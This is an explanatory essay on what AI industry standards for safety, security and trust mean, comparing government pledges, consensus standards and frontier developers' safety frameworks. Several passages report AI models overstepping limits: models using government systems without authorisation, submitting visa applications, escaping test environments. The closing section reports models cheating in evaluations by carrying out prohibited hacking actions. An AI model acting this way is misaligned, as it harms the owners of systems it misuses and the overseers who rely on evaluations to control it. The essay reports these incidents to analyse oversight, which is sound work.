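# Industry standards for AI safety, security and trust, and what it means for a company to be obliged to meet them

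## What do officials mean by standards of safety, security and trust?

An industry standard is a requirement or benchmark for judging a company's products or conduct. For example, standards cover screw threads, the padding in motorcycle helmets and the encryption of card payments. Companies must follow some standards by law, and follow many others because customers, insurers or rivals expect it. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a younger industry with fewer settled standards. Since 2023, governments have pressed leading AI companies to meet standards of "safety, security and trust", often adding that the companies have a duty or an obligation to do so.

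Officials use the phrase "standards of safety, security and trust" for very different arrangements. A company may have signed a public pledge that nobody can enforce, or it may face a regulator that can fine it, and officials can describe both in much the same way. What the company has to do depends on what "safety", "security" and "trust" refer to, and on how, if at all, its "duty" can be enforced.

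### Where the three words come from

On 21 July 2023 President Joe Biden announced that seven American companies, among them Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, had agreed to voluntary commitments on AI. The accompanying White House paper, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, presented safety, security and trust as three principles, attached a duty to each, and grouped eight pledges under them.

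| Principle | Duty, as the White House put it | What the companies pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Make sure products are safe before the public gets them | 1. Red-team their models, meaning have testers attack them to find faults. 2. Share information on risks with governments and one another |
| Security | Build systems that put security first | 3. Guard unreleased model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. 4. Reward outsiders who report weaknesses |
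| Trust | Do right by the public and earn its trust | 5. Help users recognise AI-generated sound and images. 6. Publish reports on what models can and cannot do. 7. Prioritise research on bias, discrimination and privacy. 8. Build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change |

In July 2023, the White House spoke of the companies' "duty" even though their pledges were "voluntary". Officials thought the companies already had this responsibility, but it was not yet a legal obligation. The White House called the pledges "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and added that new laws, rules, oversight and enforcement would have to follow. The companies intended the pledges to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

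Biden used similar language that day. In his *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he said the commitments would help the industry meet its "fundamental obligation to Americans" to develop safe, secure and trustworthy technology. He spoke of a "duty to earn the people's trust", and he too expected new laws. He mentioned industry standards once, under security, as something for companies to share with each other, and named none. The written paper was slightly more specific. In it, the companies promised to set up or join a forum where they could "develop, advance, and adopt" shared standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or standards yet to come. The companies would therefore help produce many of the standards that someone might later say they had a duty to meet.

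The pledges were also narrower than the speech. Where they mentioned particular models, they covered only those more powerful overall than OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 and every other model then released, which meant no model on the market on the day of the announcement. In September 2023 the White House issued a second version, *Voluntary AI Commitments*, which used the signing company's own most advanced model as the point of comparison, so it covered companies behind the leaders too. The White House also recognised in this version that "different AI actors have different responsibilities", depending on their part in developing a system.

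Other governments took up the phrase within months. On 30 October 2023 the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, agreed a code of conduct for developers of the most capable systems. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* sets out eleven actions to promote "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", and several are close to the American pledges. The G7 described the code as "voluntary guidance" and asked organisations to follow it while governments worked out more lasting rules. It wanted developers to adopt shared standards "where appropriate" and encouraged them to help write international technical standards. To check whether organisations followed the code, the leaders encouraged self-assessment and promised to develop monitoring tools. The first public reports from companies appeared on 22 April 2025, according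 to the Center for AI and Digital Policy's page *Hiroshima AI Process*. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the organisations that reported.

Officials have kept using this vocabulary since the administration that made it popular left office, but in a harder tone. In October 2026 the AI developer Anthropic told the US government that its own models had made unauthorised use of government and other systems. The Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on AI, replied that reporting and repairing such incidents "is not optional" and is "a critical national security obligation". It also invoked "public trust". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) noted that the task force had not made clear what penalty a company would face for failing to report.

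### Safety and security as engineers use the words

Engineers have long defined safety in terms of risk. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two worldwide federations of national standards bodies, publish Guide 51 for people who draft safety standards. An early edition defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm" (ISO/IEC, 1990). The third edition, *Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC, 2014), defines it as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable" and treats "acceptable" and "tolerable" as synonyms. Risk here combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. A tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a given context, "based on the current values of society".

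The definition comes with a procedure. The designer works out who will use the product, what they will use it for, and how they might predictably misuse it. She then lists the hazards, estimates the risk from each, and compares it with the tolerable level. If the risk is too high, she reduces it and repeats the process. She should first try to design the hazard out, then add guards, and only then rely on warnings, because guards fail and people ignore instructions.

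This procedure does not set the tolerable level of risk. Someone has to decide that separately, and until they do, "make sure the product is safe" has no fixed meaning. ISO and IEC advise drafters against using "safety" as a label. They prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet", since the public tends to hear "safe" as a promise that nothing can go wrong. For frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time, the tolerable level is largely undefined. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a review of Britain's arrangements by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists "missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds" first among ten gaps. The committee concluded that the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept. That is hard to reconcile with a duty to meet *industry* standards of safety if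 the industry also decides how much risk is tolerable.

Guide 51 is also narrower than the political usage because it counts as harm only injury to people's health and damage to property or the environment. A hiring tool that rejects qualified women, or a chatbot that reveals someone's private messages, may do no harm in that sense. The White House put most of its language on bias and privacy under trust, although it also asked red-teamers to look for bias under safety.

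In engineering, security usually means protection against deliberate attack. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines security as protecting people from threats such as unauthorised access and malicious exploitation, and safety as protecting them from unintentional harm. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its risk framework, calls a system secure if it can maintain confidentiality, integrity and availability through mechanisms that prevent unauthorised access and use. Common concerns include data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from, and theft of the model itself.

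The 2023 White House pledges do not divide safety from security by whether an adversary is involved. Under safety, the White House asked companies to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, both of which involve an adversary. Under security, it asked them to reward people who report "unsafe behaviors", which need not involve one. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) goes much further and argues that what AI frameworks and laws call safety is really security, because it consists of enforcing boundaries that the developer has drawn and gives no evidence that the risk of the whole deployed system is acceptable. The paper cites Britain's decision in 2025 to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and refocus it on national security and crime. The argument describes only about half of what the 2023 safety pledge covers. It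 fits the tests for weapons and hacking, but not the tests for models that copy themselves or discriminate, since neither problem requires an attacker.

The incidents of 2026 further blur the distinction between safety and security. According to a State Department official cited by Curi and colleagues, an Anthropic test model had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the department's website. The department processed none of them, and nobody had hacked its systems. If no one told the model to do this, it was an accident for Anthropic and so a safety failure, but to the department it was an outsider making fraudulent use of a government service, which looks like a security failure. An official who demands that companies meet "security standards" after such an event could mean protecting the company's models from intruders or protecting everyone else from the models. These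 require different measures, and a company could keep intruders out and still fail to prevent its models from harming others.

### Why nobody can comply with trust

Safety and security describe systems, however loosely officials use the terms, whereas trust describes other people's attitude towards a system or a company. A company does not control that attitude.

If companies had a literal duty to be trusted, a developer could breach it through no act of its own. It might carry out all eight of the 2023 pledges and still be distrusted because a competitor's agents broke into a government website the week before. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote that recent incidents, in which AI agents escaped test environments and gained access to government systems, had damaged trust in AI generally. A worse problem is that a company can win trust it does not deserve, through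 good advertising or because nothing has gone wrong yet. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, gives the example of the people who placed their savings with the fraudster Bernard Madoff. She calls the goal of more trust "a stupid aim" and argues instead for "more trust in the trustworthy, but not in the untrustworthy".

Philosophers disagree about what trust is and how it relates to reliance and belief, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* records, but O'Neill's distinction does not depend on settling that. Trustworthiness belongs to the company or the system, so people can examine it, and to some extent a drafter can write it down. NIST did so with a list of seven characteristics. In its account a trustworthy AI system is:

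- valid and reliable, so that it does the job it is meant for and keeps doing it
- safe for people, property and the environment
- secure against attack, and resilient when something unexpected happens
- transparent, with people who answer for what it does
- explainable (people can learn how it reached an output) and interpretable (they can tell what the output means)
- protective of privacy
- fair, with harmful bias kept in check

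NIST's framework treats safety and security as parts of trustworthiness, whereas the White House had listed all three as equals. It calls trustworthiness "a social concept" that is only as strong as its weakest characteristic. Some characteristics are easier to test than others. An evaluator can measure how often a medical system misses a tumour, or try to get past its access controls, but fairness is harder to test because, as NIST concedes, perceptions of it differ among cultures and may shift with the application. Improving one characteristic can also weaken another. A more accurate model may be harder to interpret, and techniques that protect privacy can make a model less accurate when data are scarce. NIST, which is now revising the framework, leaves both the choice of measures and the "precise threshold values" to human judgment.

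A drafter can therefore turn trustworthiness into a specification only in part, and only after someone has decided what to measure, what level to require and which characteristic takes priority when two conflict. A company that makes these decisions itself and publishes them gives the public useful information, but it has still chosen the standard it will be judged by.

Officials seldom distinguish trust from trustworthiness. In the eighth action of the Hiroshima code, the G7 leaders called for research that advances "AI safety, security, and trust", and in the next sentence for research that advances "safety, security, trustworthiness". A "duty to earn the people's trust" is most sensibly read as a duty to do things that would justify trust, such as labelling synthetic images and publishing test results, whether or not the public is then persuaded. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for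 digital development, described the relation more carefully. Lee (2026) reported in *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* that she compared AI with civil aviation, where layers of safeguards and standards give people the confidence to fly. On that view, good standards may produce confidence but should not list it as a requirement. According to a Gresham College lecture, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, audit and other forms of accountability support trustworthiness, and only indirectly help people to place trust well or to refuse it.

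### Four kinds of standard and five kinds of obligation

"Standard" has nearly as wide a range of meanings as "safety". At its loosest, it means a principle, a broad statement of what a company should aim for. The newest set of principles is the ten Dumfries House Principles for a "human-centred approach" to AI, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and other companies signed in December 2026, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Companies can sign principles quickly, but honest people can later disagree about whether a signatory has kept them.

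A consensus standard is a document agreed by a recognised standards body through a fixed procedure. Guide 51 is guidance for people who write standards, but it illustrates such a procedure. A joint working group drafted it, the national member bodies voted on it, and publication required approval from at least 75% of those voting. The procedure is slow, but it produces numbered clauses that an auditor can go through one at a time. Compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

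Other standards are numerical thresholds, such as a maximum rate at which a diagnostic system may miss a disease. Thresholds are the easiest standards to check but often the hardest to justify, because someone has to explain why the limit should be that number and not another.

Industry custom is what companies in a field usually do, whether or not anyone has written it down. If most leading developers bring in outside experts to attack a model before release, that is a custom, and a developer that doesn't falls below it. Custom is an awkward basis for duty because companies create it by their own behaviour. If every company in an industry is careless, each can truthfully claim to meet the standard.

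The obligation to meet a standard also varies in strength. The weakest kind is moral, and those who break it face blame. When the Biden administration issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris said in *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023) that government and civil society, as much as companies, have a "moral, ethical, and societal duty" to protect the public from harm. The "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a White House safety plan that six leading AI companies signed in September 2026, is at least partly an obligation of this kind. Duball reported it under the headline *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

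A company that fails to meet a political obligation risks a government's displeasure. The Super Intelligence Force's demand for incident reports is a political obligation, since the task force cited no statute and named no penalty. No court will enforce the demand as it stands, but a company may still comply promptly because governments buy its products and can cause it trouble in other ways.

The remaining three kinds of obligation are legal. A contractual obligation arises when, for example, a hospital buys an AI system on condition that it meets a named standard. If the system does not meet the standard, the hospital can claim compensation or end the contract. A statutory obligation comes from legislation, and usually a regulator or prosecutor enforces it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants Britain to place a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, because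 voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that government testers will see a model before its release. Finally, the law of negligence imposes a duty of care, even if no legislation mentions AI. A person whom a company has injured can sue, and a court decides whether the company took reasonable care in the circumstances.

How precise a standard is doesn't determine how binding it is. Parliament could enact a vague principle such as "prevent harm" and give a regulator power to fine companies under it. A company could also publish an exact numerical limit, fail to meet it, and face nothing worse than bad publicity.

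### Four questions to ask of any such duty

Because standards vary so much, the meaning of a claim that companies must meet one depends mostly on who owes the duty, what exactly it requires, who can check compliance, and what happens after a breach.

The July 2023 pledges are fairly clear about who promised what. Seven companies made them, and some are quite concrete, such as limiting access to model weights to staff whose jobs require it. The pledges are weaker on checking, since some called for third-party oversight of the companies' systems without giving the details, according to PBS's *Biden announces AI safeguards after meeting with tech leaders* (2023). The White House wrote nothing about the consequences of a breach.

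Officials tend to say something like "AI companies must meet industry standards for safety, security and trust", which leaves it partly unclear who must meet them. "AI companies" might mean the few developers of frontier models, the thousands of businesses that build products on top of them, or chipmakers such as Nvidia. These can do quite different things about a given risk. A developer can retrain a model, while a hospital can only decide where and how to use it.

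An official who says that companies must meet "industry standards" has not said whether that means principles, a document with clauses, a number or current custom. For frontier AI, principles and customs are easier to find than detailed documents or numbers. Brad Smith, president of Microsoft, one of the largest companies in the field, has urged industry and governments to "act with urgency" to create "real and effective safety standards", as Digital Journal reported in *Microsoft's Brad Smith calls for 'real and effective' AI safety standards* (2026). If such standards still need to be created, there is little for a company to be obliged to meet. Where governments apply standards of their own, companies may not know what those are. In August 2026 five Democratic senators pressed the Trump administration about its "opaque standards" for judging a model's risk to national security, in the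 words of the Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). A company also cannot meet "trust" as a requirement unless the official means trustworthiness and specifies which parts of it.

The last two questions go unanswered. "Must" implies a consequence for a company that falls short, but a listener cannot tell whether it would be a fine, a lawsuit, a lost contract or an angry statement, or who would discover the failure.

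A made-up rule shows how much is missing. Suppose a law required developers to get a report from an accredited auditor before releasing any model above a stated level of capability. The report would have to confirm that the model meets a named technical standard, and a regulator could fine a developer that released such a model without one. A developer could then work out in advance whether the rule applied to it, what it had to do and what it risked by not doing it. People could still object that the level is too high, that the standard measures the wrong things or that the auditors depend on the developers for their fees.

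## Which standards exist for AI companies, and who writes them?

A legislator writing a rule like that would need a technical standard to name. Standards bodies, government agencies and researchers have already published several on managing the risks of AI and securing AI systems, and any company can choose to follow them. None sets a limit on how dangerous a frontier model may be. Frontier model developers have written their own rules on that, which differ from company to company.

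### How a consensus standard gets made

A standard at ISO or IEC usually starts as a proposal from a national standards body, such as Britain's BSI or America's ANSI. If enough countries vote for the project and offer experts, a working group writes a draft. The wider committee comments, the experts revise, and the national bodies vote on a near-final text before publication. The process usually takes about three years. For AI, the two organisations share a committee, SC 42, whose experts come from companies, governments, universities and consumer groups. Neither ISO nor IEC pays them, which favours large employers that can spare staff for years of meetings.

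ETSI, a European standards body that companies can join directly, took a shorter route with its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), mainly because it built on existing work. The British government had already consulted the public on a code of practice for AI security, and Cadzow's *Polish presidency AI workshop* gives that consultation as the basis of ETSI's text. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the text also draws on guidelines from the British and American cyber security agencies. ETSI published the first version as a technical specification in April 2025. According to SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI*, ETSI needed the approval of national standards organisations to turn it into a full European Standard. That procedure ran from 8 September to 8 December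 2025, and ETSI published the standard the same month. Slovenia's standards body published its national edition on 6 January 2026. Other national bodies had until 30 September to do the same and to withdraw any conflicting national standards.

So it took eight months to promote a text that was already finished. AI companies work on a shorter cycle. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 while the national bodies were still considering ETSI's text, and Opus 4.6 about two months after they approved it. Anthropic (2026) also lists four versions of its own safety policy that took effect between 24 February and 26 May 2026, a span of 91 days, which is as long as ETSI's approval procedure. International standards can lag further behind. The European edition of ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), better known as ISO/IEC 42001, dates from 2026, more than two years after the original.

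The slowness has one benefit, which is that no single company can rewrite a consensus standard when it becomes inconvenient.

### Standards for managing risk

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard, which governs how an organisation runs itself, not what its products can do. India adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). The standard applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI, so both a ten-person firm with a customer service chatbot and a frontier developer can conform to it.

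A company that wants to conform first works out which AI systems it is responsible for, whom they affect and how much of its business the management system will cover. Senior managers adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities and provide enough money and staff. The company then sets criteria for which risks are acceptable, assesses its risks against them and decides what to do about each. It also has to assess how its systems could affect individuals, groups and society, including through foreseeable misuse. After that, it monitors how well this is working, audits itself at planned intervals and corrects the problems it finds.

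An annex lists 38 controls, or measures for reducing risk. They include setting requirements for the quality of training data, keeping event logs while a system is in use and giving outsiders a way to report harm. A company need not adopt all of them. It compares its own measures with the list and writes a "statement of applicability" justifying what it included and left out. Designated managers then approve the plan and accept the remaining risk.

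Nearly everything depends on the risk criteria, which the company writes itself. The standard even leaves the definition of risk open, and a note mentions the engineering definition in Guide 51 as one option.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework covers much of the same ground as ISO/IEC 42001. NIST, a US government agency, wrote it with public consultation but no ballot of national bodies, so it is not strictly a consensus standard. It groups its advice under four functions. A company *governs* by setting policies and responsibilities, *maps* where it will use a system and what could go wrong there, *measures* the risks, and *manages* them by acting on what it has learned. One item under "govern" is that a company should decide how much risk management it needs "based on the organization's risk tolerance". NIST has published a table that matches this item to three clauses of ISO/IEC 42001.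 A company that has followed one document has therefore done much of the work for the other, and under both it chooses how much risk to tolerate.

In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. The profile is much more specific than the parent framework, describing twelve risks, from confident false statements to help with making weapons, and suggesting more than 200 actions in response. But a company can follow as many or as few of the suggestions as it likes, so it is hard to say what would count as falling short of the profile.

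### Standards for security

Security has a longer tradition of detailed requirements, and ETSI's document reflects it with thirteen principles, arranged by stage from design to disposal, each with numbered provisions. Developers have to keep an inventory of their models and data, build separate environments for development, test models before release, publish a policy for reporting weaknesses, and delete data securely when they retire a system. Other provisions apply to the businesses that deploy a system or control its data, so ETSI is clearer than most officials about who must do what.

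ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and bans "must" from its documents. It requires developers to test a model's security before they release it ("shall"), but only recommends that they use independent testers ("should").

In August 2025, NIST also proposed a set of "overlays" that would adapt its large catalogue of security controls to AI systems. That December, it issued a preliminary draft of a cyber security profile for AI.

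*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the American research institute RAND, describes five levels of security against the theft of model weights. Each level is defined by the attackers that the defences should be able to stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 3 should stop criminal gangs and company insiders. Level 4 should stop the ordinary operations of the most capable state hackers, and level 5 should stop the operations to which those states give top priority. RAND is not a standards body and nobody voted on the levels, but Google DeepMind uses them in its safety framework, and Anthropic uses them in recommendations to the industry.

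### Requiring a process and requiring a result

Clause 6.1.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 tells a company to establish a process for assessing AI risks. The process has to identify risks, analyse their consequences and likelihood, and compare them with the company's criteria. It must also ensure that repeated assessments "can produce consistent, valid and comparable results". Suppose two developers of medical chatbots assess the risk of a dangerous answer about dosage. One accepts one such answer in 10,000, and the other accepts one in a million. Both can satisfy the clause if they followed a sound process and kept records, even though the first accepts a rate of dangerous answers a hundred times as high.

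Under provision 5.2.4-1.2 of ETSI's standard, developers "shall release cryptographic hashes" for the model components they make available to others. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and any change to the file produces a different hash. A customer who downloads a model can calculate its hash and compare it with the published one. If the two differ, someone has altered the file or it has become corrupted. If the developer hasn't published a hash, it has not met the requirement, and outsiders can see this without reading its internal records.

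A clause that requires a result can be harder to check. Another ETSI provision requires developers to design AI systems to withstand adversarial attacks, but doesn't specify how strong an attack or how often the system may fail. A third calls for "proportionate" protection of confidential model weights. Under that provision, a company could argue that a locked server room is proportionate, and a critic could argue for RAND's level 4.

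ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on how much harm a product may do, although the public probably imagines such a limit when an official calls for companies to meet safety standards. Its process requirements are still useful. A company that never considered a risk at all would fail clause 6.1.2, and the paperwork gives an auditor something to examine. A standard that applies to hospitals, banks and AI developers can hardly set one acceptable error rate for all of them, and numbers go out of date quickly when the technology is changing.

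### The rules that frontier developers write for themselves

Frontier developers have begun to set their own limits. At an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024, leading companies promised to publish frontier AI frameworks, documents explaining how they assess and limit the most severe risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a comparison by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, reports that twelve had kept the promise and six, including Mistral AI, had not. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of China's best-known developers, had neither made the promise nor published a framework.

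Most frameworks have an if-then structure. The company names a dangerous capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. If a model reaches the threshold for that capability, the company applies stronger safeguards. Companies also draw on the general standards when they write these frameworks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices fit new laws, lists ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework among its influences, although neither contains thresholds for biological weapons.

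The companies also exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its papers cover topics such as testing for dangerous capabilities, and one from 2024 describes the common elements of existing frameworks. Such papers record industry custom and can help a new developer learn what the others do, but no national bodies vote on them.

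If an industry standard for frontier safety existed, companies would strengthen their safeguards at roughly the same point. The table compares version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) with the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| AI that speeds up AI research | A model could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one | A new generation of model arrives in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and this continues for several months |
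| AI that hacks computer systems | No separate threshold | "High" and "Critical" thresholds |
| What happens at a threshold | The company carries out its own plan, and separately recommends stricter measures for the whole industry | At High, no release until safeguards are sufficient. At Critical, safeguards during development too |

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a doubling of the pace of progress, while this OpenAI threshold is a fivefold increase. The companies use different baselines, so the figures are not exactly comparable. If 2024 was an average year for the period, a model that tripled the pace would cross Anthropic's threshold but not this one, though it might already have crossed a lower OpenAI threshold.

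It is also hard to tell when a model has reached such a threshold. Within six weeks, Anthropic had to clarify that "two years of progress" meant a doubling in how fast AI capabilities improve, because readers could also take it to mean a doubling in researchers' productivity. Under the previous version of the policy, the company had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research. But it admitted that it was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence that the model had crossed it, and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like".

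The difference on hacking is larger. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cyber security. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this means that with the right tools and access the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Meeting this threshold triggers the strongest safeguards in OpenAI's framework. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework has four thresholds, two for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by AI systems and one for automated research. None is specifically about hacking, and the company's change log up to May 2026 lists no new threshold. The framework therefore does not commit Anthropic to protecting a model like Astra as carefully at any particular level of hacking ability, though the company may well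 do so under other policies.

Other companies define their thresholds differently. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind ties its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining those terms. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI and xAI use these definitions slightly differently in their frameworks, but the dollar amounts differ by at least a factor of one hundred.

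Companies also disagree about what they must do if their competitors do less. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. It replaced that approach in February 2026, arguing that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world might become less safe. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, it recommends that every frontier developer have security at roughly RAND's level 4 for automated AI research, but it does not promise to meet the industry-wide recommendations alone. The version of OpenAI's framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed also lets the company consider competitors' practices when judging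 whether its own safeguards are adequate.

Frontier developers therefore use the same type of document, with partly overlapping lists of dangers, but they set different thresholds. An official who tells them all to "meet industry standards" on severe risks is telling each of them to do something different. The requirements can also change within weeks. OpenAI, for example, was rewriting its framework by August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

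### What wider comparisons have found

Researchers have also looked for common ground across many measures at once, most relevantly in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* by Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative posted in July 2025. The code is a voluntary document that helps developers comply with EU law, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes it as the work of independent experts. For each safety and security measure in the code's third draft, the researchers searched more than a dozen companies' public documents, such as frontier frameworks and the reports that accompany new models, and collected the relevant passages.

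For most of the measures, the researchers found relevant passages from at least five companies. This is good evidence that the code's demands were not new to the industry, since a developer that called a typical measure impractical would have to explain why several competitors had written about doing something similar. It is weaker evidence of an industry standard, because five companies out of more than a dozen is a minority, and a relevant passage may describe a much weaker practice than the measure requires. The researchers warned against reading the study as a sign of legal compliance. They also worked from a draft of the code, and the final version came out the day before the institute posted their study.

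The SaferAI comparison in December 2025 used a stricter test. Stelling and colleagues graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm commitment earned more than a statement that the company "may consider" something. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, OpenAI got 33%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best available practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

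The 18% and 54% figures help explain the July result. Good practices exist, but they are scattered across companies. Anthropic was the only company to schedule its tests by both elapsed time and growth in computing power. G42, a developer based in Abu Dhabi, was the only one with a formal risk committee of managers. Amazon described its security measures in far more detail than most. The most consistent practice was having a procedure for deciding whether to go ahead with a model, for which ten of the twelve companies earned at least half marks. The frameworks were weakest at setting numerical targets and limits. No company gave a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get round them, and none stated how probable a severe harm could be before it became unacceptable.

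The percentages depend heavily on the method. The researchers describe their benchmark as aspirational, and they graded what companies had written, so a careful company that publishes little would score badly. They ranked Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, while another rating project, which also looked at research and other activities, put Google DeepMind far ahead. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. Anthropic's score is for a version of its policy that it has since replaced. But the documents lack numerical limits however the criteria are weighted.

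The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with measures in the EU code. One measure is to base decisions about developing and releasing a model on whether its risks are acceptable. A company can only do that if it has decided what "acceptable" means, and all twelve frameworks in the SaferAI study scored below 25% on defining it.

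### Should companies write the standards they have to meet?

Companies that write their own standards can choose ones they already meet and lower any that become inconvenient. There is some evidence of this from xAI, which published a draft framework with specific capability thresholds. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, with hacking abilities that exceeded the draft's thresholds, and published a final framework without the thresholds in August. The timing does not prove that xAI removed them because of Grok 4, but anyone who had relied on the draft could no longer hold the company to them.

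Anthropic's record is more mixed. In October 2024 it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after its own three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. In May 2025 it narrowed one of its security standards to exclude sophisticated insiders, and later that month it applied the standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. The longer interval and the narrower standard may both have been sensible, but outsiders had no say in either. But Anthropic voluntarily disclosed the missed deadline and three other shortcomings, which a company interested only in looking compliant would be unlikely to do.

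Companies also write some rules that take extra resources to follow. Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring, introduced as Astra approached the Critical threshold, adds about 20% in computing overhead.

Defenders of the present arrangement reply that only the developers know enough to write the standards, because they see models months before anyone else and have the records of how those models behaved in training. OpenAI has begun to draft guidelines for "safety cases", structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough, to cover the training of its most advanced models. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* bases these guidelines on OpenAI's "current learnings". An outside committee would have struggled to write them, because few people outside a handful of companies have ever supervised such training, and at ISO's usual pace it would have taken years.

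This is a strong argument for involving developers in writing standards, but a weaker one for letting them do it alone. RAND's researchers wrote the security levels that Google DeepMind and Anthropic now cite, and ETSI's requirements grew out of a government's public consultation, so outsiders can evidently write things that developers find useful. Technical knowledge also settles only part of the question. A developer may be the best judge of how likely its model is to help someone make a weapon, but government should decide how much of that risk society accepts, as the House of Commons committee concluded. Developers also have a financial interest in that decision.

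The EU code requires developers to meet the "state of the art" in several areas without explaining who decides what that is. The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), a memo written with the Oxford initiative, argues that companies' acceptance of a practice should not be enough to make it the state of the art. Anyone, including a developer, could propose a better method, but independent experts would have to be able to check the claim, for instance by reproducing the results. The method would also have to be technically feasible and worth its cost. The EU's AI Office would then decide whether it had become the new state of the art.

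Anthropic similarly writes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe, and which of those arguments are adequate. It would like governments to harmonise their rules, and suggests that standards bodies and auditors could do some of this work in the meantime. Developers would still supply most of the evidence, so the third parties would need enough access and expertise to notice if something was missing.

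## How can anyone tell whether a company meets a standard?

Before outsiders can check a company's evidence, someone has to turn the standard into something a test can measure. For example, any company could sign the principle "the agent must not take unauthorised actions", because it leaves open which actions are unauthorised and how often an agent may take them. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, such as sending emails or changing files. To reach a verdict, a tester needs a precise requirement, a threshold, a test and a rule for what to do with the result.

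### From a principle to a test

Two people who read the same record of an agent's work should be able to agree on whether it broke the requirement. For example, Britain's AI Security Institute counts a model as cheating in its evaluations if it goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. The same approach works for an office agent. If a customer authorises an agent to read her calendar and draft replies, opening the payroll folder breaks the requirement, even if it does no harm. Vaguer instructions need an extra rule. A customer who tells an agent to "sort out my trip" may or may not have authorised it to buy a non-refundable ticket, so the requirement might add that the agent must ask before spending money.

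The tester should measure what agents do, because an agent might pass a written exam on the rules and still break them. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions in hacking exercises but then carried them out. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview also recognised the rules, but treated its own exceptions to them as acceptable.

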